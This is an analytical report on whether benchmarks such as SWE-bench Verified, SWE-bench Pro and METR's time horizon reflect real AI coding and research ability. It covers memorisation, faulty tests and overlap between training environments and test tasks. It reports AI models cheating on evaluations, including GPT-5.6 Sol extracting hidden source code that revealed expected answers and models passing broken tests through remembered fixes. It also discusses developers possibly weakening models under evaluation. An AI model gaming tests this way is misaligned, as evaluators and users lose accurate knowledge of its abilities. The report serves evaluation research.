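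A buyer's choice of success measure would show whether it put skill or benchmark scores first. Surge AI lets some developers train on a full dataset and pay only if it "moves the metrics that matter". If the agreed metric is a public benchmark, the seller earns most by supplying tasks as close to that benchmark as the contract allows. The seller would have a reason to study the daily work of the developer's own engineers if the metric were the share of their requests that the agent completes without help.

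## SWE-bench Verified: what happened to a benchmark that developers trained towards

SWE-bench Verified tests whether agents can repair ordinary software, and its decline as a benchmark is better documented than that of any ML engineering benchmark. After OpenAI released it in August 2024, researchers built large training sets in the same format, and the best scores rose to 97 per cent within two years. OpenAI stopped reporting results on it in February 2026.

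### Bug reports and hidden tests

Each task comes from a GitHub bug report or feature request that programmers have already resolved. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the set-up, in which the agent gets the text of the report and the project's code as it stood before the fix, and has to change the code. The changed code must then pass two sets of tests that the agent cannot see. One set fails on the old code and should pass after a correct fix, while the other already passes and checks that the agent has not broken anything else.

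One task is to fix a bug in Django, a toolkit for building websites, that lets usernames end in a line break. The pattern that checks usernames ends in a dollar sign, which in Python matches either at the end of the text or just before a final line break. The fix replaces the dollar sign with a marker that matches only at the end of the text.

The original SWE-bench (2023) has 2,294 tasks from 12 Python projects. More than half come from two projects, Django (850) and the algebra package SymPy (386), according to the programmer Simon Willison's *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update* (2026). Three software engineers checked each of 1,699 tasks, and OpenAI kept 500 for SWE-bench Verified.

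### Training sets in the same format

Pan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym*, applied SWE-bench's own scripts to 11 other Python projects and obtained 2,438 training tasks. They then fine-tuned a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters on 491 successful attempts by stronger models. Its score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 7.0 to 20.6 per cent. Part of the gain probably came from the model getting stuck less often. Before training, it got stuck repeating the same action on 29.4 per cent of the tasks.

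Setting up old versions of software takes a lot of manual work, so *SWE-smith* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2025) introduces bugs into working projects instead. For example, a language model rewrites a function badly, or a script deletes a condition. The system keeps the change if at least one existing test then fails. Producing 50,137 tasks from 128 projects took $1,360 and about 20 hours of one researcher's time. After training on 5,016 successful attempts by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a 32-billion-parameter model scored 40.2 per cent, a gain of 33.4 points.

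Both teams excluded SWE-bench's 12 projects, and *R2E-Gym* (2025) did the same for its training set of 4,578 tasks. This is still training on the test task, but the training tasks don't contaminate the benchmark. *SWE-smith* describes an experiment that came closer to the test. Yang and colleagues trained their model further on 700 attempts at planted bugs in SymPy, using a version of the code from before the test issues. Its score on 22 later SymPy issues rose from 33.3 to 42.4 per cent, a gain of two issues, and its performance elsewhere fell slightly. A developer could do the same with Django, the source of more than a third of the original benchmark, without training on any test item.

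By February 2026 the gains from same-format training were larger. *Immersion in the GitHub Universe* (2026) reports that a model with 30 billion parameters improved from 22.0 to 64.0 per cent. Commercial developers could also buy coding tasks that sellers advertised as compatible with SWE-bench.

### Scores from 2024 to 2026

Yang and colleagues collected the first two scores in this table. The others come from *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), for which the testing company Vals AI ran 88 models, nearly all in the same simple scaffold.

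| Model | Released | Scaffold | Score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | SWE-agent | 23.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | SWE-agent | 58.2 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | mini-SWE-agent | 69.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | mini-SWE-agent | 78.2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | mini-SWE-agent | 97.0 |

Changing the scaffold can affect a score as much as switching to a new model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 33.6 per cent with the SWE-agent scaffold and 53.0 per cent with OpenHands. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, models scored significantly higher when Epoch upgraded its scaffold, test environments and token limits in February 2026. *SWE-rebench* (2025) warns that people often tune scaffolds on parts of SWE-bench, which can fit the scaffolds to this benchmark in particular.

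### OpenAI's audit of February 2026

In the six months before the audit, the best reported score had risen only from 74.9 to 80.9 per cent. OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from the models or from the tasks. It chose 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in at least 82 of the problems (59.4 per cent).

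In 49 of these, the tests require details of the code that a correct solution need not share. One task is to make a tool read Python's type hints, but its tests import a function called get_annotation, which the bug report never mentions, so a correct solution that uses another name fails. In another 26 problems, the tests check for things the agent was not asked to do. A SymPy task describes one fault in a function, but the original programmer fixed three at once and the tests cover all of them. The other seven problems have miscellaneous faults.

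OpenAI chose problems that a model often failed, and faulty tests are one cause of failure, so the 59.4 per cent figure cannot be applied to the whole benchmark. If the other 362 problems had no faults, the rate for all 500 would be 16.4 per cent, still well above the 5 to 10 per cent that Epoch AI had estimated earlier.

OpenAI also found that models had seen some of the problems in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. In one, the tests require a new Django parameter that the task description does not specify, and the model noted in its reasoning that the parameter was added around version 4.1. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash over up to 15 turns per task. All three could reproduce details of some original fixes or task descriptions. Gemini recalled a fix involving usernames from the task's identification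 number alone.

Remembering the published fixes helps an agent pass the faulty tests, because it then knows the function names in the original code. An agent that solved every problem except the 82 with faulty tests would score 83.6 per cent. Claude Opus 5 scored 97.0 per cent, or 485 problems, so it must have passed at least 67 of those 82 if the tests were unchanged. It may have guessed some names from a project's naming conventions, but so many passes are hard to explain without some memory of the published fixes.

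### SWE-bench Pro

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. The benchmark's public set has 731 tasks in Python, Go, TypeScript and JavaScript, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. OpenAI's February audit had found memorisation there too, but less often, and no model could reproduce a complete fix word for word.

In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reported that the best score on the replacement benchmark's public set had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. An automated filter had flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. After AI agents examined these in detail, a researcher judged 200 to be broken. Human engineers reviewed the same tasks and counted 249 broken ones. OpenAI therefore estimated that about 30 per cent of the benchmark is broken, and withdrew its recommendation.

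Some faults make a task easier. The most common of these, according to the engineers, was weak tests that let incomplete fixes pass, which they found in 9.4 per cent of all tasks. The best model scored 80.3 per cent, or about 587 passes, but the engineers judged only 482 tasks to be sound. It therefore passed at least 105 broken tasks, through weak tests, lucky guesses or memory.

### Four explanations of a rising score

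A score on such a benchmark can rise because agents have become better at repairing software, practised the format, memorised particular items, or benefited from faults in the tests. These causes overlap, so their contributions do not add up exactly to the total, but some comparisons give a rough idea of their size.

Memorisation should help a model less on issues that programmers reported after its training. On issues from January and February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 65.3 per cent and GPT-5.2 solved 64.4, according to AI Productivity, which is 13 and 11 points below their scores in Vals AI's test on SWE-bench Verified. But fresh issues also differ in difficulty. Opus 4.6 solved only 51.7 per cent of an earlier set of 48 fresh tasks, AI-Radar reports, so its scores on the two fresh sets differed by about as much as its scores on the newer set and SWE-bench Verified.

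Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, avoid this problem by disguising the original tasks. Their system reworded the bug reports, renamed files and functions, and reordered and rewrote some code without changing what it does. Django's QuerySet might become LedgerSuite. Scores fell by 6.0 to 14.4 points across four models. Renaming lowered scores the most, while rewording the reports had almost no effect. In one example, an agent needed 217 actions instead of 37 to reach the same fix.

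This is good evidence that agents benefit from recognising the project, but not all of that benefit is cheating. A programmer who knows Django well also works faster in it, and misleading new names would slow anyone down. To check whether the disguise simply made tasks harder, Chen and colleagues applied it to 110 fresh issues, and GPT-5.4-mini solved 19 of them (17.27 per cent) both with and without it. But the model had lost about a quarter of its successes on SWE-bench Verified, and the same proportional loss here would have been only four or five issues, a difference small enough to be masked by chance. GPT-5.4-mini also scored only 46.8 per cent on SWE-bench Verified before the disguise, compared with 73.0 in Vals AI's test with the same scaffold, so the size of the effect may differ for agents that work longer on each task.

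Anthropic's evidence, however, counts against word-for-word recall as the main cause of its newer model's higher score. Claude Mythos Preview scored 93.9 per cent in April 2026, compared with 80.8 for Opus 4.6, according to *Claude Mythos Preview*, a summary of Anthropic's report on the model. A companion page, *SWE-bench*, explains that an AI auditor rated how likely each fix was to be memorised. When Anthropic removed every problem the auditor flagged for any model from all the models' scores, the newer model's gain remained at every threshold for flagging. The auditor could still miss a model that remembered the idea of a fix and wrote its own version.

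Human judgement gives a better estimate of how much the tests overstate agents' ability. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), the research organisation METR asked four maintainers, who decide which changes a project accepts, to review 296 AI-written patches without knowing who wrote them. The maintainers accepted only 68 per cent of the original human fixes, so METR adjusted for this. After the adjustment, the models' average success rate was still 24 percentage points lower than under the automatic tests, and maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the passing patches. Some of the rejected patches were badly written, while others broke other code or did not solve the problem.

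Maintainers also know what their projects need, and the agents had no chance to learn this through feedback. METR therefore does not treat the gap as a limit on what agents can do. METR's study also does not confirm that tests often reject good work. Maintainers looked at failed patches for 27 issues and found only one valid patch. This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's audit, though maintainers may have rejected some working patches for their style.

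The best estimate of real improvement comes from the same study. On its 95 issues, 30 patches from Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed the tests, compared with 63 from Claude Sonnet 4.5. A straight line fitted to all five models' results rises about 28 points a year. METR found that acceptance by maintainers rose 9.6 points a year more slowly, which would mean about two thirds of the improvement survived their review. This estimate is shaky because METR calls its trend result only suggestive, and because a memorised fix could satisfy a maintainer as well as a test. However, results on newer tasks support the view that agents have improved. On a benchmark from the data company Snorkel AI (2026), Claude Opus 5 solved 62.1 per cent of tasks, a 40 per cent improvement over Opus 4.8.

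No comparison shows how much of the leading models' scores comes from practice with the benchmark's format. Training on SWE-Gym and SWE-smith raised scores by 14 and 33 points without using any of the test projects, but such training also teaches useful skills, such as finding the right file. Testing on fresh issues doesn't remove the advantage from practice, because they have the same format as the old ones. A researcher could have maintainers judge a small model's work on loosely worded requests before and after it trains on the benchmark's format. If the gain largely disappeared on these requests, it would have come mostly from the format.

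### Lessons for machine learning engineering benchmarks

The cheap supply of similar tasks carries over directly, since SandMLE generates small Kaggle-style tasks much as SWE-smith generates bugs.

Faults in a benchmark also matter more as scores rise, on MLE-bench as on SWE-bench Verified. When the best agents solved 40 per cent of SWE-bench Verified, 82 faulty problems hardly affected the comparison between them, but above 80 per cent these problems decide the ranking. The best MLE-bench agents are now near that level, so a difference of a few points between two of them may depend on the 11 competitions with known faults.

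Machine learning tasks have different faults from SWE-bench Verified. A Kaggle metric scores only predictions, so it cannot reject a good model because a function has the wrong name. Paper-replication tasks are more exposed to this problem, because a rubric can require one way of writing the code when others would work. An agent that remembers a bug fix already has the answer, and in METR's sample the original fixes changed only 17 lines on average, whereas an agent that remembers a Kaggle strategy still has to turn it into working code and a trained model. This gives some protection against memorisation, though less on tasks built around existing research code, such as those in *DeltaML-Bench* (2026), which raises the same concern.

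The disguise experiment suggests a better contamination check for MLE-bench. Chan and colleagues reworded only the competition descriptions, and that kind of change made almost no difference on SWE-bench Verified. An evaluator could instead rename the files and columns of each competition and see whether the medal rate falls, using fresh competitions as a control. Fresh Kaggle competitions are much scarcer than fresh GitHub bug reports, which appear every day.

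## METR's time horizon: what developers gain from a high score and from a low one

METR's time horizon expresses an agent's ability in hours of human work, so it reaches a much wider audience than SWE-bench scores, which mainly interest people who build or buy coding agents. Investors cite it as evidence of fast progress. Evaluators use it to judge whether a model could automate AI research, which developers' safety policies treat as a danger. A developer may therefore want investors to see a high score and evaluators to see a low one.

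### From working time to a horizon

METR introduced the measure in March 2025. METR paid professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do a set of tasks, recorded how long they took, and ran AI agents on the same tasks. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is how long the professionals take on tasks that the model has a 50 per cent chance of completing. Agents usually finish these tasks much faster than people do.

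To find the horizon, METR fits a curve to the model's successes and failures:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β · log₂(h/t)))

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time a person needs, h is the model's horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half. If h is one hour and β is 0.6, the model completes 80 per cent of 12-minute tasks and 20 per cent of five-hour tasks. Real models behave roughly like this. Thomas Kwa, the paper's lead author, put the 80 per cent horizon at about a fifth of the 50 per cent one in *All of Thomas Kwa's Comments + Replies*.

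The original collection had 170 tasks from three sets, according to Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*:

| Set | Tasks | Content | Human time |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWAA | 66 | Single steps of software work | 1 to 30 seconds |
| HCAST | 97 | Software, ML and cybersecurity tasks | About 1 minute to 30 hours |
| RE-Bench | 7 | ML research engineering | At least 8 hours |

RE-Bench is the task set closest to AI research. Its tasks include speeding up a low-level program for graphics processors, fine-tuning the small language model GPT-2 to answer questions, and running an experiment on how performance changes with scale. In *RE-Bench*, Wijk, Lin and colleagues gave people and agents the same conditions: a working but improvable solution, a machine with one to six H100 processors, and a way to score their progress.

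In RE-Bench, 61 human experts made 71 eight-hour attempts at the tasks. They made some progress in 82 per cent of the attempts and matched or beat a strong reference solution in 24 per cent. When both had two hours per task, the best agents of the time scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours the experts were narrowly ahead, and with 32 hours, spread over several attempts, they scored twice as high as the best agent. The agents ran on o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the comparison is long out of date, but the human results are still a useful baseline.

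Wijk and colleagues published RE-Bench's seven environments and the agents' recorded attempts, so a developer could train on those environments with almost no extra work, or build similar ones.

### How few tasks it takes to move the score

In 2025 the horizons of the best models were between one and four hours. *How to game the METR plot* (shash42, 2025) points out that only 14 of METR's tasks fell in that range. METR had published a description of each HCAST task, and most of those in that range were cybersecurity contests or ML engineering tasks. A developer that wanted a longer horizon could write similar tasks or order them from a data company.

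A commenter on the essay pointed out that Claude Opus 4.5 solved about 75 per cent of METR's tasks and GPT-5 about 70 per cent, yet the horizon of Opus 4.5 was roughly twice as long. If all 170 tasks counted equally, that gap would be eight or nine tasks, so practice that helped a model solve nine more could double its horizon.

METR's margins of error are wide. In a note on the limits of the measure, one of the paper's main authors at METR puts Opus 4.5's time horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95 per cent interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. He sees little point in caring whether a new model is 10 or 20 per cent above the previous best.

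The essay also suggests that the curve METR fits may produce the steady exponential trend. A METR employee responded by fitting a quite different curve and still found exponential growth. He attributed the growth to METR's tasks being spread fairly evenly over a logarithmic scale of length and to models' raw scores rising at a fairly steady rate. shash42 agreed that the choice of topics was the bigger problem, because the topics match what developers are working on.

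Witkin adds two more sources of error. The first is that about 34 per cent of all HCAST tasks have public solutions. Of the task families METR used for the horizon, he could identify 35, and 21 of those had public tasks or solutions. He also thinks the human times are too long. METR paid people by the hour, with bonuses for speed, and most of them did not know the code they were working on. METR's engineers were 5 to 18 times as fast as these workers on problems from METR's own software.

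Defenders of the measure reply that a constant error doesn't change the rate of growth. If every human time is twice as long as it should be, so is every horizon, but the horizons still double at the same pace. Witkin doubts that the error is constant, since expertise probably saves more time on long tasks than on short ones.

If training on tasks similar to METR's doubled every model's time horizon, the trend would be one doubling too high, but its slope would be correct. If developers train on more such tasks every year, the slope is too steep as well. The growing trade in training environments makes this second case more likely, though nobody has measured how much it contributes.

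### The guess about o3

The question of practice arose in April 2025 with OpenAI's o3. METR estimated its time horizon at about an hour and a half, compared with 54 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but o3 did poorly on RE-Bench. In an online discussion, *Why does METR score o3 as effective for such a long time*, a reader asked how both results could be right.

Kwa replied that o3 had solved some HCAST tasks longer than four hours on which no earlier model had done well. He guessed that the tasks in o3's training "are just more similar to HCAST tasks than RE-Bench tasks", but said there were other possibilities. He knew the test tasks well but gave no information about o3's training data, so his explanation is speculation.

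Chance is another possible explanation, because METR's RE-Bench result for o3 came from only five tasks. Other readers suspected that o3 had tried to cheat more often on RE-Bench than elsewhere. On HCAST, o3 could also use up to 16 million tokens per attempt and Claude 3.7 Sonnet only 2 million, according to *METR's preliminary evaluation of o3 and o4-mini*, a discussion of the results. A METR employee did not expect this difference to matter much, since earlier models had stopped improving long before the limit. OpenAI's description of o3's training data, which lists sources such as public internet data and data from partners, is too general to confirm or refute the guess about o3's training.

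Kwa also forecast that horizons would double every three to four months on well-defined tasks that developers can use for reinforcement learning, and every seven months on more realistic work. One of his reasons was that in his daily work he saw a growing gap between what models could do on well-defined tasks and how well they could work with METR's code. He also noted that recent models often cheat, which suggests that reinforcement learning teaches some behaviour that is useless in real work.

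Starting from one hour, a horizon that doubles every three and a half months reaches almost 11 hours after a year and 116 hours after two, while one that doubles every seven months reaches just over 3 hours after a year and almost 11 after two. Kwa expected the faster trend to end at some point, perhaps because developers would learn to apply reinforcement learning to realistic tasks, in which case the slower measure would catch up.

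### What is documented and what is inferred

There is good evidence that investors pay attention to the time horizon. *Measuring is not enough anymore*, an essay by someone who built one of METR's tasks, quotes two partners at the venture capital firm Sequoia. Citing METR, they wrote in January 2026 that if there was one exponential curve to bet on, it was the performance of agents on long tasks. A high score probably also helps a developer attract business customers and researchers, but the evidence for this is weaker.

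Developers' reasons to want a low score come from safety policy. Wijk and colleagues designed RE-Bench because developers and governments wanted early warning of agents that could automate AI research, in time to introduce security and deployment measures. These measures cost money and can delay a product. A developer could keep its score down by giving evaluators a weakly prompted model or too little computing time. None of the works discussed here contains evidence that a developer has done this to METR.

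According to shash42, OpenAI has openly targeted cybersecurity and ML engineering in its Codex models, and these are the main topics of HCAST's middle range. But shash42 explicitly does not accuse OpenAI or anyone else of doing this for the sake of METR's graph, since developers have other reasons to want these skills.

An employee of an AI developer made the same point in another online exchange. He wrote that his colleagues cared about long tasks, especially AI research tasks, for reasons unrelated to METR's benchmark. He also thought that outsiders exaggerate how much developers care about benchmarks, since ordinary users don't know the results. An employee has an interest in saying this, but it is plausible because developers use agents in their own research.

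A METR researcher offered some indirect evidence that companies are not chasing the time horizon. If they were, he argued, business customers would choose models by it and company plans would include target horizons, and he saw no sign of either. *Measuring is not enough anymore* says that developers do aim for higher scores on the graph and that this drives some short-term progress, but it offers no evidence.

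Whatever a developer's reason for giving a model practice, the model gains the same advantage on similar test tasks. The developer's motive matters when it affects choices that outsiders can't see, such as which of several model versions to submit for testing.

Safety concerns can also lead a developer to lower its model's score without meaning to mislead anyone. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on about 60 per cent of METR's one-to-two-hour tasks but on none of the two-to-four-hour tasks. The longer range had only six tasks, most of them cybersecurity contests. shash42 suspects that Anthropic had avoided training its models for such contests because the skill is dangerous. If so, the model's horizon of about an hour understated its ability at other long tasks.

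### What the thresholds for AI research depend on

The version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework that METR applied in June 2026 has two levels for AI self-improvement. A model reaches "High" if it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a capable mid-career research engineer would have in 2024. It reaches "Critical" if it can fully automate AI research. Signs of this would include a superhuman research agent, or several months of progress at a pace that delivers a generation's worth of model improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024.

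Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, as revised in 2026, also defines its threshold by the pace of research. AI reaches the threshold if it compresses two years of progress, at the average rate from 2018 to 2024, into one year.

Neither company defines its threshold by a benchmark score, but benchmarks still serve as evidence, and they are better for ruling out a danger than for confirming it. As Wijk and colleagues argue, agents that do much worse than human experts with equal resources probably cannot automate those experts' work. A high score doesn't prove that agents can, because RE-Bench tasks are smaller than real research projects and have clearer goals and faster feedback.

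Ruling out a danger this way gets harder as scores rise. In June 2026 METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often than any other public model METR had run in the same scaffold. In one task it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The estimated horizon depended almost entirely on how METR treated such attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Horizon (hours) | 95% interval (hours) |
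|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard) | 11.3 | 5 to 40 |
| Leave them out | 71 | 13 to 11,400 |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 | Beyond the reliable range |

METR considered none of these figures robust. It still concluded that the model had not reached OpenAI's Critical level, citing the long-term trend in AI capabilities and other benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI, the model's developer. METR's judgement therefore rested largely on benchmarks, though not on the time horizon.

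The evidence about Anthropic is more direct. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), relaying an MIT Technology Review report, mentions a November 2026 METR study that found AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic. If the study and Anthropic's policy measure progress in the same way, a doubling would roughly meet the policy's threshold. A benchmark score inflated by practice would not by itself produce such a finding. But the published study is heavily redacted, so it is hard for outsiders to check.

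Because of this shift towards internal evidence, a developer with mixed incentives can now show investors a long horizon and tell safety evaluators that the same horizon overstates what the model can do. The two claims may both be true. To make this harder, evaluators could ask the developer before the test how far it expects the score to exceed the model's performance on the company's own work, then publish the answer with the result.

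### A ceiling for safety and a forecast of useful work

METR has long suspected that its tasks overstate what AI models can do. Its *Research Update* (2025) warns that models may do better on work that a program can grade, because reinforcement learning relies on such grading, and that people may then overestimate how useful the models are. The later METR note adds that developers can also train on such tasks, so to avoid any overstatement of real-world ability, a benchmark would need tasks more realistic than those in the developers' own training. On this reasoning, a benchmark result is a rough upper bound on what a model can do in practice.

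This matters more for some uses than for others. For example, a hypothetical model has a horizon of 20 hours on the benchmark but only 5 hours on a company's own work, because it has practised similar tasks to those in the benchmark. If a safety rule requires extra protection at 40 hours, an evaluator who sees the 20-hour score correctly decides that the model is below the limit, because its horizon on real work is even lower. If the benchmark horizon later rises to 40 hours while the real one is 10, the developer adds protection sooner than necessary, which costs money but doesn't make anyone less safe.

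A manager who takes the 20 hours literally makes a worse mistake. She gives the agent jobs that would take an employee 20 hours and expects it to complete half of them. With the curve given earlier and β at 0.6, it completes only 23 per cent, so she would have to check every result and redo most of the work. She needs an estimate of what will probably happen, and an upper bound is of little use for that.

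In its note, METR also warns against this use for other reasons. Some jobs are worth handing to an agent only if it succeeds at least 98 per cent of the time. Doubling an agent's horizon does not double the share of work it can take over. Horizons also vary by a factor of 40 to 100 between kinds of work, and are far shorter for tasks that require looking at a screen than for software or mathematics.

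The upper bound can fail if the evaluator didn't bring out the model's full ability, which a developer that wants a low score has reason to prevent. It can also fail if agents work under better conditions inside a company than in the test. Wijk and colleagues note that an agent's output is very cheap compared with human labour, so a developer could afford to run many more attempts than a benchmark allows. And when the interval around a horizon extends to thousands of hours, as one of those for GPT-5.6 Sol does, the bound no longer rules out anything of interest.

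### Results from developers' own research

Data on work inside AI companies can test the forecasts more directly. In September 2026 the writer Ramez Naam read OpenAI's results on its own research tasks as flat. Two months later he examined newer figures from OpenAI and data from Google. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by Naam, concludes that real work is messier than benchmarks and that the tasks AI completes in real work are much shorter. From June to October, the length of task that OpenAI's agents completed 80 per cent of the time grew far more slowly than extrapolations of METR's trend predict.

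This is what one would expect if practice on well-defined tasks raised benchmark scores faster than useful skill, and it fits Kwa's forecast of 2025. But it does not show that practice is the cause. Real tasks need more background knowledge and more contact with other people, so a model with no special practice would also do worse on them. Staff may also give better agents messier assignments that would take a person just as long, which would make the measured horizon grow slowly even if the agents were improving quickly. Four months is also a short period, and Naam used little data from Anthropic, which has published less detail.

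Other measures show a similar gap. On 20 November 2026, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update on public models' ability at AI research. Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks models can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

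METR also included tasks that require judgement. Newsroom America reports that in one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Designing evaluations is a normal part of AI research, and developers would find it hard to train for because no program can easily grade the result. That makes it a useful check on the benchmark trend, although models may do badly on it simply because it is harder.

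METR has also tried to measure research work in money. In an experiment on the nanoGPT speedrun, it calculated an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which people and an agent achieve the same improvement. The agent achieves more than people on smaller budgets and less on larger ones. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that human contributors needed about 16 hours, or $2,500, for each 1 per cent of extra speed. METR gave six models up to $10,000 per run. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 achieved real improvements of about 1 and 1.5 per cent, and the six models' estimated horizons ranged from zero to $3,300. METR stresses that its figure for human costs is very uncertain. Developers can also train models on speedruns.

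OpenAI could make its internal data more informative by setting aside a few hundred real requests from its researchers, with their original wording and files, and giving them to each new model. Researchers who didn't know which model had done the work would judge whether they could use it. Because every model would get the same requests, changes in what researchers assign wouldn't hide progress. OpenAI would have to keep the requests out of training, which may be difficult because records of its researchers' work are some of its best training material.

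## Measuring the overlap between training environments and benchmarks

Outsiders can't check how closely a large developer's private training environments resemble METR's tasks or MLE-bench. Researchers who build their own environments can, and several groups reported such comparisons in 2026. Most of the published figures come from comparing the wording of task descriptions. This is a good way to find copied test items, but it can miss tasks that are worded differently and need the same program.

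### Shared runs of words

An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words, or of the tokens a language model splits text into. A common test for contamination uses runs of 13. If G(x) is the set of all 13-word runs in description x, training task a overlaps with a benchmark when

G(a) ∩ G(b) ≠ ∅

for at least one test task b. The overlap rate is the share of training tasks for which this is true.

In *TMAX*, Ivison, Yin and colleagues (2026) applied this test to 13,565 command-line tasks that they had generated for reinforcement learning. No task shared a 13-word run with Terminal-Bench 2.0 or with Terminal-Bench Lite, a related benchmark for developing command-line agents. They also tested six older training sets. Five had no overlap, and in the sixth, TerminalTraj, about 28 of 5,500 tasks (0.5 per cent) overlapped with Terminal-Bench 2.0. They did not repeat the check for Terminal-Bench 2.1,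 on which they report most of their results, because it is a modified version of 2.0.

The test raises few false alarms, because unrelated texts rarely share 13 words in a row unless both contain the same standard instructions. But it can easily miss a lightly edited copy. Replacing every thirteenth word of a 600-word description changes only 46 words, yet leaves no run of 13 words that matches the original. The test would count this copy as clean even though 92 per cent of its words are unchanged.

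### A test with a yardstick

Hu, Pramanick and colleagues (2026), in *TEV*, tried to find out what a low overlap figure means. They built 1,170 training environments, including 242 for ML, and compared them with several benchmarks. The main one was a set of 18 computing and mathematics tasks from Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of professional work. No environment shared a run of 8 or more words with any test task. The only phrases they shared were short and generic, such as "not modify files under input".

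They also calculated the Jaccard similarity, which ignores word order. If A and B are the sets of different words in two descriptions, then

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The similarity score runs from 0, for two descriptions with no word in common, to 1, for two with the same vocabulary. For each test task, Hu and colleagues took the highest similarity to any training environment. They then ran the same program on test tasks from a single benchmark to see how similar tasks from the same source are.

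| Test tasks | Compared with | Tasks sharing a 13-word run | Median similarity to nearest task | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents' Last Exam | Training environments | 0 of 18 | 0.22 | 0.38 |
| Agents' Last Exam | Each other | 2 of 18 | 0.28 | 0.34 |
| Terminal-Bench 3.0 | Training environments | 0 of 22 | 0.14 | 0.18 |
| Terminal-Bench 3.0 | Others in the benchmark | 22 of 22 | 0.24 | 0.37 |

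The second row shows a weakness in the 13-word test. Sixteen of the 18 tasks from Agents' Last Exam share no 13-word run with any of the other 17, although all 18 belong to the same section of the benchmark. A training task as similar to these tasks as they are to each other would therefore usually pass the 13-word test. The Terminal-Bench 3.0 tasks all fail it when compared with one another, but only because they end with the same standard instruction.

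The Jaccard figures are more informative. At least one of the 18 test tasks in Agents' Last Exam is closer in vocabulary to a training environment (0.38) than any of them is to another test task (0.34). This comparison somewhat overstates how close the training environments are, because each test task was compared with 1,170 environments but only 17 other test tasks. Terminal-Bench 3.0 is clearly further from the training environments.

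Hu and colleagues' method of building environments explains how the wording can differ so much while the work stays similar. They aimed their training data at this section of Agents' Last Exam and based its structure and difficulty on real task specifications, including the 82 competitions of MLE-bench and its development set. They never copied a source's prompt, input, answers or grading text. Because the method replaces the wording, a comparison of wording will show almost no overlap.

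The titles suggest that some training environments closely resemble tasks in the test. One environment's task is an "AWS cost optimization analysis", and the test includes an "AWS Cost Optimization Analysis". Another environment trains agents to recover a retail data warehouse, and the test has a retail warehouse clean-up. A third environment and one of the test's five ML tasks both involve checkpoint consolidation, which means joining the separately saved parts of a large model's weights. Tasks with matching titles may still differ in what they require.

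These matches do not appear to have produced many complete solutions. After training, a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model solved five of the 18 test tasks at least once in five attempts, compared with three before. Both additional tasks were in mathematics and science. In the categories that contain the three matching titles, the model solved the same number of tasks as before, though its average partial scores rose.

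The results on Terminal-Bench 3.0 are harder to interpret. Hu and colleagues' selection includes four ML tasks. The untrained model never solved any of them, and the trained model succeeded in 19 per cent of attempts. Its chance of at least one success in five attempts, averaged over the four tasks, was 25 per cent, which is consistent with solving one task about three times in four and never solving the other three. One of the four tasks is again about checkpoint consolidation. If that is the task the model learned to solve, the gain is weak evidence of transfer. The category averages do not show whether it is, but rescoring both models without the checkpoint task would.

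### Comparing files, sources and meaning

Some training tasks start from a public dataset. In *Scaling Scientific Discovery Environments for Turn-Level Agentic RL*, for example, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) pair an open scientific dataset with a hypothesis for the agent to test. A benchmark may use the same dataset with a different question, and comparing task descriptions would miss that overlap.

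An auditor can look for shared data by comparing file hashes, which are short codes that a program calculates from a file's contents, so identical files have identical hashes. Hu and colleagues use hashes to make sure that each environment has different input files. The method takes little computation and almost never produces a false match, but it can miss shared data because saving a table with its rows in another order changes the hash.

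Comparing the names of sources solves that problem if the records are good. Xu and colleagues' catalogue lists the source, origin and file structure of every dataset, which an auditor would need. A shared source is weaker evidence of overlap than a shared file, since a large public archive holds thousands of unrelated datasets.

Even tasks with different data from different sources can require the same analysis. Xu and colleagues sort datasets into five types, such as tables and time series, and generate hypotheses for each type from a library of templates. Two tasks from one template may need the same statistical test on different columns. Collections built from public scientific data will unavoidably have some similar topics and methods, which does not indicate a leak.

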